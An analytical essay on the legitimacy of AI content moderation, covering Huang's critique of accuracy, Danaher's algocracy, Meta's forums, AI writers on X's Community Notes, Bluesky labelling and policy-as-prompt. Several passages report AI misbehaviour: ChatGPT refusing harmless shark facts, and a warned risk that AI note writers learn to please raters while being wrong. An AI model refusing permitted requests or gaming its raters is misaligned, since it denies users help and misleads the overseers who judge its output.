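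Output legitimacy depends on agreement about what a good result is. Legal systems largely agree about spam, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, so a platform earns some legitimacy by removing them reliably. There is no such agreement about the Atatürk post. Leaving it up is a failure by the standard of Turkish law, which makes it a crime to insult Atatürk's memory, but a success by the standard of the Greek user who wrote it, and measuring results cannot settle which standard to use.

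Fair procedure carries over most easily from one country to another. A platform can notify users, give reasons and hear complaints in the same way in Greece and Turkey, even where the law on insults differs. However, Schmidt and Wood define accountability as including possible sanctions for misconduct, and a company's own complaints desk cannot sanction the company. EU regulators can fine a platform under the DSA, but in many other places no comparable body has that power.

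So an AI moderator can improve results, and it can improve parts of the procedure if it gives users fuller explanations than before. But it cannot supply input, because applying a rule better does not give anyone a say in it.

### Why accuracy is the wrong target in hard cases

Most research on language models as moderators measures how often they get the answer right. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that this is the wrong measure for hard cases, since people have not agreed on a right answer. An accuracy score compares the model's verdicts with human labels. Similarly, Facebook has used a separate panel of three reviewers to check its moderators' first decisions. When reviewers disagree, the score mostly measures how closely the model agrees with the reviewers whose labels the company chose to count.

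Huang cites the U.S. Supreme Court as evidence that expertise does not remove such disagreement. In the twenty years to June 2024, the Court decided 43 free-speech cases. Twenty-six of them (60 per cent, though Huang says about two-thirds) produced dissenting opinions, and in seven the justices split five to four.

These figures can't show how common hard cases are on a platform, because the Court largely picks its own docket and tends to pick questions on which lower courts have disagreed. Huang quotes Meta as saying that most posts either clearly violate its policies or clearly don't. Even among the Court's difficult cases, 17 produced no dissent. Disagreement also doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since a dissenting judge usually thinks the majority missed it. But Huang's argument requires only the weaker claim that if experienced judges with months to deliberate cannot agree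 which answer is right, a platform has no neutral answer key for grading its model.

He gives four conditions, any of which can make a case hard:

- **The facts or context are unclear.** An American may read "William is such a Cheesehead" as affection for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team. A Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War.
- **The rule is vague.** Meta removed a post containing a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, under a rule against "support" or "praise" for dangerous individuals. The Oversight Board objected that the rule gave no examples of either.
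- **Two rules or values conflict.** The photograph of the Vietnamese girl was both child nudity and news.
- **The wording of a rule works against its purpose or against a higher principle.** Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because "cowardly" alleged a defect of character. The Board agreed that the removal followed the Community Standards and overturned it anyway, on the basis of Facebook's own stated values and international human-rights law.

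The last example is the strongest argument against accuracy as a goal. A model that applied the Community Standards perfectly would have removed the comment, and its evaluators would have marked the removal as correct.

How hard a case is seems to depend partly on the case itself, not only on who judges it. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of posts, along with a policy resembling X's, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate it. Six reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, did the same task. On the harder choices, people tended to take longer and the models tended to generate more text. A platform might therefore be able to spot hard cases without knowing the right answers, though two judges who both hesitate over a post can still reach opposite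 decisions.

Huang sets different criteria for the two kinds of case. Easy cases call for accuracy, speed and transparency, by which he mainly means telling users about decisions and publishing figures on how the system performs. He wants accuracy judged across groups as well as in total: a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time is still worrying if gay users or racial minorities suffer most of the remaining errors. Hard cases call for justification, meaning reasons that address the facts, the rule and the user's objections, and for participation, meaning that users can be heard, comment and appeal. (He would give language models mostly an assisting role in all this.)

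His criteria for hard cases omit consistency. He mentions it elsewhere as part of the accuracy of a whole system, but he also warns that applying rules uniformly on a global platform can impose one set of values on everybody. That is a fair warning about uniformity between cultures, but a much weaker objection to treating two users in the same position alike. Suppose two people in the same town post the same bitter joke about the same politician, and the model removes one post and leaves the other. Each user might have accepted either outcome, but the one whose post was removed cannot reasonably accept that the other's stayed up, and no explanation of her own case will resolve that.

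Justification also depends on consistency. If a platform tells a user that it removes jokes that mention a weapon, then leaves up the next one, it has not given her its real reason. Lazar lists consistency among the basic limits on governing power, along with authorship, transparency, accountability and the possibility of resistance. A mandate should therefore add consistency to Huang's two criteria, and allow for differences between countries by writing them into the rules, where people can see and dispute them.

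### Rule by algorithm

Automation might damage legitimacy even if the principal had plenty of it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain the ways people can take part in decisions and understand them, not one in which machines seize power. He worries that institutions will adopt algorithms for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and gradually lose the ability to explain what they do.

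Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the knowledgeable. If good outcomes make power legitimate, and some people know better than others how to reach them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because rulers owe the ruled reasons they can understand. Danaher replaces the experts with algorithms and argues that growing reliance on them threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in and understand them, and this reliance reduces the scope for both.

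Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers know why the items are arranged this way, but they couldn't find anything without directions from the software. He thinks this is too little understanding when a decision is coercive. People should be able to examine the factors that produce a result, though not every line of code. A user who is told only that "our technology looks for threats" is in about the same position as the warehouse worker.

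Whether the argument applies to a platform depends on what the AI replaces. Danaher was writing about public authorities and systems that mine large datasets for patterns. Facebook's contractors never offered users much participation or comprehension, and they did not have to record their reasons. Huang cites estimates that reviewers spend about 10 to 30 seconds on an item, and studies in which language models produced explanations similar to people's, and sometimes fuller. With policy-as-prompt, a platform could publish the exact instruction that the model received, which it could not do for what a human reviewer had in mind.

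Another argument, which Danaher attributes to the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, is that limiting human discretion can make decisions fairer by protecting minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because designers can build the same bias into the software, but he accepts that any gain in fairness has to be weighed against the loss of comprehension. Meta's wrongful deletions of Arabic posts are a reason not to assume that fairness would improve.

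The case for AI giving better reasons is also weaker than it looks. Huang notes that models can explain hard cases well once a person has told them the outcome, even when they might not have understood the content by themselves. This helps a reviewer who has to write a notice, but it also means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of why the decision was made. If a model can defend removing a post as readily as keeping it, a user who contests its explanation may be disputing reasons that played no part in the decision.

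Lazar's objection concerns trust and accountability more than comprehension. When a legal system gives people discretion, it can appoint them properly, check that they are reliable and hold them individually accountable if they abuse it. A language model that weighs vague principles "by its own lights" has not been appointed in this way and cannot answer for the result. Lazar calls this "governance by prompt" and thinks it presumptively conflicts with procedural legitimacy. The company can answer for the model, as the instrument view holds, which meets part of the objection but does not make the model's discretion more trustworthy.

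He also points out that some of law's virtues are almost accidental. A state cannot police everyone all the time, so it needs people to know the law and mostly obey it voluntarily. It therefore has to publish its laws, and people can break them openly in protest. A filter works even if nobody knows its rules or chooses to obey them. In 2016, a Norwegian editor and Norway's prime minister could post the napalm photograph, and everyone could see Facebook remove it. If software had blocked the picture at upload, there would have been much less to see, although the editor could still have protested on his newspaper's front page. A platform that automates enforcement therefore has to provide publicity and room for protest deliberately, and its mandate should include a duty to publish the rules the model actually applies.

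*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a decision illegitimate when it leads to breaches of the duties rulers owe the public, not by itself. Algorithms do not seem able to owe duties, so the paper concludes that standards made for human government do not apply to them in the usual way. On a platform, the company behind the model can still owe users those duties, so this conclusion matters less than it might seem.

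### Whether users accept the decisions

Experiments have found that people are fairly lukewarm about the legitimacy of AI moderators. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants, who each rated decisions from more than one source, considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries. But whether they agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it.

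The experiment predates the widespread use of language models as moderators, so participants probably pictured a cruder algorithm. The more recent *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Respondents judged the legitimacy of hypothetical juries that would decide whether content was harmfully misleading. Experts again received higher legitimacy ratings than both lay juries and a computer algorithm. Ratings of lay juries rose when Martel and colleagues described them as larger, politically balanced and able to discuss the content before deciding.

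Both results suggest that a platform would lose some acceptance if it let an AI decide contested posts instead of a visible panel of experts. They do not show how people would react to an AI whose reasoning they could read and question, since participants responded mainly to a description of the decision-maker. Both samples were also American, a serious limitation when most of the people affected live elsewhere.

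The more awkward finding is the weight people give to the outcome. Pan and colleagues conclude that any process will face challenges from people who dislike its results. This is tolerable in an easy case, because most people will like the result. In a hard case, somebody with a reasonable view always loses, so a platform that tried to maximise acceptance would end up siding with the larger group. Perceived legitimacy is therefore a poor guide to who has the right to decide, and a survey showing that users trust the AI would not substitute for a mandate from them.

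Users in one region can also disagree sharply with headquarters about the rules. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and had ten Arab annotators judge each one, first under Facebook's Community Standards and then by their own opinion. The study found a clear gap between the annotators' understanding of the standards and Facebook's enforcement of them. Posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians are especially contested, and annotators from another region might have sided with Facebook more often. Still, the gap appeared even when the annotators applied Facebook's own text, so publishing a rule does not ensure that users interpret it as the company does.

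### Giving the public a say

Facebook once let its users vote on its governing documents and promised to treat a result as binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012, when it had about a billion users, it proposed to abolish this procedure. Some 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the change, but the rule required about 300 million voters, so Facebook went ahead. In practice the votes could not bind Facebook, because no global platform could plausibly reach the required turnout.

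Meta's current method replaces mass voting with samples of the public. In November 2022 it announced Community Forums, which mostly use deliberative polling, a technique the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a cross-section of the public. The participants then read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and the organisers survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue.

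Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which ran the first global forum with Meta, counted more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries. They discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's name for its shared virtual spaces, and their views shifted towards giving platform owners more authority to act against it. A forum on AI chatbots in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, from the same lab. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or that use past conversations, as long as users are told. In October 2024 another forum considered how far AI agents should act on their own initiative and how agents and users should interact.

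None of this bound Meta. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta described the recommendations as "non-binding" and promised to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any action. Its page on the forums now says that the findings "inform" product and policy decisions. Meta's own account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), also offers the results to other companies and governments. A Meta representative told the magazine Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", but Meta can drop that commitment without consequence, so it is as free as it was before.

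The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that grew out of the British government, considers the forums feasible and says they produce informed discussion and concrete recommendations. BIT designed and ran some of them for Meta, so it is partly judging its own work. Its claim about feasibility is still credible, since thousands of people took part. For the first global forum, Meta also had outside advisers check whether the briefing materials were neutral, which answers one common criticism of sponsored consultations.

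The choice of questions is a larger problem. The three forums with Stanford dealt with virtual spaces, chatbots and agents, new products for which Meta had few settled rules to defend. (Meta did ask users about misleading posts on climate change in an earlier pilot without Stanford.) Meta did not use any of the three forums to ask whether Facebook's rule on hate speech was right, or how many wrongful removals users would tolerate in exchange for fewer threats. The second question would suit a deliberative poll well because it involves a trade-off between values, which engineers are not specially qualified to make.

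In Schmidt and Wood's terms, the forums add some inclusiveness and openness to the process and a little input. They would add considerably more if an outside body could set the questions and Meta had to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing by a fixed date. Even then, a sample of a few thousand could not authorise Meta in Lazar's sense, though it could tell a policy team more about what informed users want than the team could guess.

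### Human rights as a common standard

Since no world electorate exists, many scholars and the Oversight Board look to international human-rights law for rules that a platform did not invent. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 19 allows restrictions on expression only if they are set out in law and necessary for one of a few listed aims, such as protecting the rights of others. The treaty binds states, while companies have a responsibility, but not a treaty obligation, to respect human rights under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011).

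This gives a platform a source of authority outside itself. Users can also invoke it against the company's own rules, as in the "cowardly bot" case. A rule so vague that users cannot tell what it forbids fails the first part of the test, and permanently banning someone for one mild insult would almost certainly fail the last. For an AI moderator, the first part supports publishing the model's instructions, since users can hardly learn what they may say from an unpublished prompt.

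The objection is that the standard gives no clear answer in the cases where it would be most useful. Whoever applies it must judge what is "necessary", and states that accept the same treaty judge this very differently. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the American constitution generally protects it.

Even courts disagree about what international human-rights law requires. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that Switzerland had violated a Turkish politician's freedom of expression by convicting him for publicly calling the Armenian genocide an international lie. Huang describes an experiment in which researchers gave the same speech to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. It answered that the speech should stay up, because more context was needed to tell whether it belonged to a campaign of hatred or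 misinformation. The model reached the same result as the majority, but the seven dissenting judges had the context and still disagreed. A platform that simply instructs its model to respect international human-rights law leaves the model to settle the question that divided those seventeen judges.

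## Choosing the role the AI will play

If a platform does not want a model to decide the question that divided the judges in *Perinçek*, it can instead have the model collect the background to the speech, pass the case to a person, or suggest a verdict that takes effect only if a person agrees. The table lists seven roles, roughly in order of how much they let an AI decide.

| Role | Power that passes to the AI | What speaks for it | How it tends to widen |
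|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that gathers context | It selects the facts a reviewer sees | Reviewers may not know the slang or the politics | Reviewers stop looking for what it left out |
| Sorter of easy from hard cases | It determines which posts nobody will examine | People can spend their time on contested posts | Managers under pressure class more posts as easy |
| Proposer whose output people approve | It sets the agenda and the wording | People keep a veto | Approval becomes routine as volume grows |
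| First-instance decider | Its verdict stands until somebody appeals | It can act on a threat within seconds | Verdicts become final when users don't appeal |
| Final decider | No person corrects its reading of the rule | It is cheap, and one model treats like cases more alike than many reviewers do | Its verdicts become training data for its successor |
| Ranker of feeds | It determines how many people see each post | Nobody could order billions of feeds by hand | Staff use it against posts that break no rule |
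| Drafter of rules | Its wording applies to every later case | It can quickly find gaps in a long policy | Staff adopt drafts they have not tested |

The order is only rough. A drafter decides less than a ranker does if a committee rewrites its text line by line, but if the committee is in a hurry, the drafter can in effect write the rules. Ranking comes after final decisions because anyone can check a final decision against the written rule, while there is usually no written rule to check a ranking against.

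A role can widen without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a platform introduces a model that summarises the context of a post, and a later version ends each summary with a suggested verdict. A reviewer with 10 to 30 seconds for each post will probably accept most of these suggestions, at which point the model has effectively gone from assisting to deciding. Neumann and colleagues also warn that when an AI takes over applying a community's rules, the community's members lose expertise, which presumably leaves fewer people able to notice the model's mistakes. A mandate should therefore specify the AI's role and what it may show to the people it assists, and require a new decision by the principal before the AI takes on another role.

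At the extreme, a platform can give an AI several roles at once. Matt Schlicht, who launched the discussion site Moltbook in January 2026, told NBC News that his own AI agent welcomed new members, made announcements, deleted spam and restricted abusive accounts without his involvement. This account is the founder's own, and Moltbook's members are also meant to be AI agents, so it is a weak precedent for a platform where people post.

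### Huang's workflow: the model sorts and people decide

Huang would use language models to sort, inform and explain, and leave hard decisions to people. In his workflow, an older classifier first assigns each post to a category. If the category rarely causes disputes, as with child sexual abuse images or copyright infringement, the classifier decides the case. If the category often causes disputes, as with hate speech or incitement to violence, a language model estimates how hard the case is.

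Human moderators take the hard cases and any case a user appeals. They can ask the model for background, such as what "Cheesehead" means to a Dutch reader, and after they decide, the model drafts an explanation for the user. The user can contest the result in a conversation with the model. Expert reviewers take cases that are still in dispute or especially important.

Cost and technical limits are part of the reason for this division. When Huang wrote, a language model could take a few seconds to assess a post, much longer than a classifier, and one study he cites found that a model was less accurate when given several policies at once. Models are getting faster and cheaper, so a drafter shouldn't rely on these limits. Huang's other reason, that people don't agree on the answers to hard cases, will still apply as models improve.

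The workflow depends heavily on sorting easy cases from hard ones. Engineers with access to a model's internals can read the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer. Without that access, they can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model for a confidence rating. A platform can also have a person and a model judge the same post and treat any disagreement as a sign of a hard case, though this would be practical for only a fraction of posts.

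Most of these methods detect a model's uncertainty, which can differ from controversy among people. A model trained mainly on American text might confidently interpret "William is such a Cheesehead" as a joke about football every time, and no Dutch reviewer would see the post. Huang acknowledges research showing that models tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty matches human disagreement poorly. Sorting by category has a similar weakness. A classifier could file the napalm photograph, one of Huang's own examples of a hard case, with child sexual abuse images, and then no person would look at it unless somebody appealed.

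So a sorter has more power than its title suggests. A moderator's ruling on a hard case does well on the four-question test because her superiors can see it and reverse it. When a sorter confidently misfiles a post, they don't know there is anything to reverse. Huang notes that in a crisis, managers can adjust the required level of confidence to send more cases to human reviewers. They can also send fewer when money is short, and users would notice no change in the rules. A mandate can limit this by specifying who may change the required level of confidence and by sending reviewers a random sample of the posts the model classified as easy.

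### Community Notes: the model writes and people approve

X, formerly Twitter, has given AI the role of proposer. Its Community Notes are short texts, usually with sources, that appear under a post to correct it or add context. Volunteers have written and rated them since 2021. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes too, while only people rate them. X adopted this division and admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. The paper reports no results, and three of its authors worked on Community Notes.

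**How ratings decide.** X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. It looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, using what researchers call a bridging algorithm. Li and colleagues give its core, a formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i(u) is how generous this rater is. The factors f(u) and f(n) represent viewpoint, so their product is high when a note suits people who think like this rater. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's own helpfulness score, and X shows the note if that score is high enough. The algorithm infers all these values from past ratings. Its input doesn't label raters as left or right, but their factors turn out to follow politics closely.

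An invented example shows the effect. Count "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, give the members of two camps the factors +1 and −1, and ignore μ and i(u). Nine people from the first camp find a note helpful, and one person from the second does not. The formula fits these ratings exactly if f(n) and i(n) are both 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the nine and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the one. Five people from each camp rate another note, and four of each five find it helpful. Viewpoint now explains nothing, so f(n) is 0 and i(n) is 0.8. The second note scores higher with 80 per cent approval than the first does with 90. (The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, which holds back notes with few ratings.)

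**How the AI drafts a note.** Anyone can connect an AI writer to X if it passes a quality test. The largest such writer is the Community Writer, run by X's Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of that team, describes how it works. Users request a note on a post, or ask X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true, and X collects such posts into feeds. A model predicts which posts could earn a published note and drops many of the others. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts, and each drafts up to three notes or declines to write one. Other models pick the best drafts and reject those that raters would probably dislike. After submission, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

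X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit a day, based on its hit rate with human raters. The hit rate is the number of notes that raters approve minus the number they reject, as a share of the writer's recent notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent up to 500. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten notes to receive a verdict, its limit falls to about two a day. This is a good model for other mandates, because the AI's powers shrink when people reject its work, without a manager having to act.

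AI writers took over much of the writing within a year. In an early count reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center found eight AI accounts writing between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes the public saw each day. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, found that one AI had become the most prolific writer by November. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes, according to Indicator. By June the Community Writer alone was writing 52 per cent, by its own team's count.

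Miller and colleagues describe this as an addition to human writing, and the daily number of published notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the Community Writer still had its June share in September, all other writers together were publishing about a tenth fewer notes than before AI arrived (0.48 × 1.86 ≈ 0.89). These figures are compatible with Li and colleagues' earlier concern that people might lose interest in writing once AI did it at scale, though a change in what people post on X could also explain them.

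**Helpfulness.** Two comparisons of AI and human notes seem to contradict each other. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that X published 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with those people wrote on the same posts. X published 13.07 per cent of the AI's notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones.

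Neither comparison is entirely fair. The R Street Institute compared AI writers, which must pass a test and write about posts that users have flagged, with all human volunteers, who can write about any post. In Li and Bakker's experiment, on posts with both kinds of note, people wrote two-thirds of their notes before the AI's appeared, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI's. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. This recalculation is better evidence of how raters judge quality, though it covers only one AI writer.

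Raters in both studies complained more often that a post didn't need a note when the note was written by AI. Li and Bakker found that their AI sometimes took jokes and opinions literally and corrected them. This weakness matters for choosing the AI's role, because a proposer's main power is to decide what to bring up.

Li and colleagues warned that an AI writer trained to please its judges might become good at sounding neutral and well sourced while being wrong. One version of Grok in the Community Writer learnt from past ratings, and several of the filters predict future ones. Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, and do not check whether the notes were true.

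Li and colleagues also predicted that AI writers could produce more notes than people have time to rate. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for publication. AI notes are not the only cause of the shortage, since the R Street Institute found that human notes were more likely to remain undecided (79.5 per cent, against 71.5 per cent for AI notes). The Community Writer's notes also received only 22 per cent of all ratings but made up 52 per cent of published notes.

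It achieves this efficiency partly by selecting what raters see. In X's widest feed, the model that predicts success dropped about a quarter of the posts on which human writers went on to publish a note. Those posts still got notes because people can write about any post. If human writers left, nobody would write notes on the posts the filter wrongly dropped. The R Street Institute suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with a strong record. That would probably get more notes published, but it would favour the biggest AI writers, which already have strong records, and make it harder for newcomers to build one.

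X has since given AI a role in editing notes too. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 of these notes. The revisions often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely adopted suggestions that rested on a subjective judgement about policy. Grok now decides which of the volunteers' objections change the text, although people still decide whether the note appears.

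The approval system works because a note only adds information and can wait. The R Street Institute found that notes which reached a verdict took a median of about six hours, and one in ten took nearly two days. That is too slow for removing a threat to stab somebody at a party the same night. A bridging vote also produces no result when the camps disagree, so a platform that used one for removals would leave up the posts that divide people most. Leaving them up may be right for political opinions, but it is wrong for threats against an unpopular group.

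### Moderation that users choose

While every X user sees the same notes, Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in February 2024, lets users choose part of their moderation. Since March 2024 anyone has been able to run a labelling service, which attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Users subscribe to the services they want and choose whether each label hides a post, puts a warning on it or does nothing. Bluesky also runs its own service, which users of the official app can adjust but cannot unsubscribe from.

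If an AI ran one of these services, its idea of rudeness would affect only its subscribers' feeds, and any of them could end that by unsubscribing. This comes closer to the authorisation Lazar asks for than any of Meta's forums did. The Greek user and the Turkish user also wouldn't need a common rule on insults to Atatürk, since each could pick a service that suits them. The AI might settle hundreds of open questions without governing its subscribers, because its answers apply only to people who accept them and can leave.

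However, this works only when the harm falls on the reader. Lisa H. could subscribe to a service that hides threats and would no longer see the post about stabbing her. Everyone else on the way to the party could still read it, and not knowing about the threat might put her in more danger. The same problem arises when somebody posts a person's home address or intimate pictures. That person needs the post to disappear for other people, but she can't change their settings.

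Removing illegal content requires a central power for similar reasons. People who want to see images of child sexual abuse will not subscribe to a service that hides them, so somebody must be able to delete the images from the servers. Bluesky keeps this power for the servers it runs. If it gave the power to an AI, the AI would need the same limits as on any other platform, and it would be deciding some of the most serious cases.

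People whose accounts are labeled haven't chosen the labeling service either. If a popular service labels an account extremist, thousands of subscribers may stop seeing that account. Its owner can appeal, but the same service hears the appeal. A popular service can therefore end up governing people who never subscribed to it.

Choice also disperses power only if users spread across several services, and most people leave default settings alone. The AI writers on Community Notes illustrate the risk of concentration. X let outsiders run them from the start, and Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that began the entry test, of which 32 went on to publish notes for rating and 19 were still active. Yet X's own writer produced more than half of the notes the public saw.

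### Why ranking is hardest to confine

Bluesky users can also choose who orders their feeds. On most large platforms the company's own system orders them, and this ordering affects what people read far more often than removals do. A typical ranker gathers candidate posts, predicts how a particular user would respond to each, and uses those predictions to give each post a score.

X published code for its main feed in January 2026. According to the accompanying documentation, a model that borrows its architecture from Grok uses a person's past activity to predict how likely they are to like, repost, reply to, block or report each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for acts such as blocking, and adds up the results. Elon Musk had said in October 2025 that Grok would read every post to match it with interested users. What X released in January was narrower,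 a predictor of engagement and not a chatbot that judges posts by a written policy. (X may have changed the system since then.)

The weights act as rules. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a photograph of a garden and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For an angry post about immigration, the chances are 4 per cent and 3 per cent. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 5, the photograph scores 0.15 and the angry post 0.19, so the angry post comes first. If a reply counts for only 2, the photograph comes first, by 0.12 to 0.10. The higher weight has much the same effect on every feed as a written policy in favour of quarrels would.

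The methods for supervising an AI that moderates posts work badly on one that ranks them. A reviewer can check a removal against the ban on credible threats, but she has no rule for deciding whether a post should have been fortieth in somebody's feed, so she has no false positives to count. Even the engineers who set the ranking weights don't know in advance which topics or groups will lose readers, because that depends on predictions the model has learnt from users' behaviour.

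An author can see when a platform has removed her post, but if it reaches 200 people instead of 2,000, she usually can't tell whether the ranker held it back or her followers found it dull. The DSA requires platforms to notify users when they demote a post as a penalty, but not when it ranks low in the ordinary way. It also requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings, and the largest ones to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. These rules help readers who want a different feed, but do little for an author whose posts now reach few people.

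A mandate can still limit a ranker from the outside. It can list information the ranker may not use, such as a user's inferred religion, and require a named person to approve and publish each change to the weights. It should also forbid the platform from using ranking as a punishment unless the post's author gets the same notice and right to appeal as for a removal. Otherwise, a platform that requires human review before its AI removes a post could avoid that review by having the AI rank the post so low that nobody sees it.

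### Drafting the rules

An AI that drafts rules looks easier to supervise, because people can read the draft before they adopt it. The danger is that the draft will suit the system that has to apply it. Neumann and colleagues warn that communities may reword their rules so that an AI won't misread them, and gradually limit the rules to what the AI can handle.

Suppose a model often misjudges whether a threat is credible, and the policy team asks it for a clearer rule. The model might suggest banning a list of violent phrases, whether or not the threat is credible. Its decisions would then match the rule far more often, so it would score better on a test of accuracy, but the rule would ban the line about Lisa H. in a review of a slasher film. Before adopting the draft, the policy team could catch this problem by applying it to cases that people had already decided and explaining every outcome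 that changed.

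## How a written rule becomes a model's decision

After a policy team adopts a rule, somebody has to turn it into an instruction that a model can apply to new posts. With policy-as-prompt, that instruction contains the policy itself and replaces the labelled examples that a classifier needs. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), based on work at the music service Spotify, points out that this removes a protection against error. If one reviewer misreads a policy when labelling examples, thousands of labels from other reviewers reduce the effect of the mistake. A prompt lacks that protection, so its text has to express every nuance of the policy.

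AI companies now build models for this purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, as Neumann and colleagues describe it, takes whatever policy a developer supplies, reasons about a post under that policy, and returns a label with an explanation. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Meta's Llama Guard is simpler, taking a list of harmful categories and labeling each post safe or unsafe.

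### A post about a dead brother

Suppose a platform bans "praise for violent organisations". A woman posts a photograph of her brother in the uniform of an armed group that the platform considers violent. "My brother died last night," she writes. "He was the bravest man I ever knew, and he died for what he believed in." She doesn't name the group. Armed groups use tributes to dead fighters to attract recruits, so one careful reviewer might remove the post, while another might leave it up because people have a right to grieve for their relatives. The ban leaves at least five questions open.

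| What the ban does not settle | What fills the gap if no person does |
|---|---|
| Whether praising a member praises the organisation | The sense of "praise" that the model picked up in training |
| Whether this group counts as violent | Whatever the training text contained about the group |
| Whether a uniform in a photograph counts | The engineers' choice to send the model the photograph or only the words |
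| Whether mourning is an exception | The nearest example in the prompt, or the developer's own safety training |
| What to do when the writer's intention is unclear | The list of labels from which the model has to choose |

A policy team could answer all five in advance. Meta has answered the last one for its policy on dangerous organisations, where the default is to remove the post. But a model can apply that default only if somebody puts it in the prompt.

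The policy rarely goes into the prompt unchanged. Somebody shortens it, adds definitions or breaks it into bullet points, and Palla and colleagues note that this person may be an engineer with no training in policy. An edit that looks purely stylistic can change which posts the policy bans, and the editor might not notice. For an experiment, Palla and colleagues wrote several versions of a hate-speech policy that they intended to mean almost the same thing. The original covered "praising, supporting, or calling for violence" against protected groups, and the concise version covered "endorsing or advocating" it. The sister's post praises a man who fought, but it's hard to say that it advocates anything. If the ban on praising violent organisations were edited in the same way, her post would probably stay up.

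The policy team can't easily check whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. It can compare the model's labels with people's, as Palla and colleagues suggest, but in hard cases people also disagree with each other.

Many prompts also include a few example posts with the right answers, a technique engineers call in-context learning. A prompt might label "Rest in peace, uncle" as permitted and "Glory to our fighters" as a violation. The sister's post resembles both, and the examples don't show which features made one permitted and the other a violation.

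Some of the instructions the model follows may come from its developer rather than the platform. In the prompt stack, the developer's instructions rank above the platform's, and the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only where it is compatible with those above it. If the developer has told the model to treat anything favourable to an armed group as dangerous, the model might not apply the platform's sentence "relatives may mourn", and the platform may have no way to read the instruction that overrode it. Neumann and colleagues base this argument on how the models work and do not measure how often such conflicts occur in moderation. A platform that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines can avoid part of the problem because it controls the instructions.

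It can't avoid the developer's training, which nobody can read or delete as they could an instruction. Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's early rulebook and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, gave an example in a Harvard talk reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024). When ChatGPT launched, he said, it would not tell users facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad. A moderator trained similarly might remove the sister's post because it contains a uniform and a death, regardless of how the policy defines praise.

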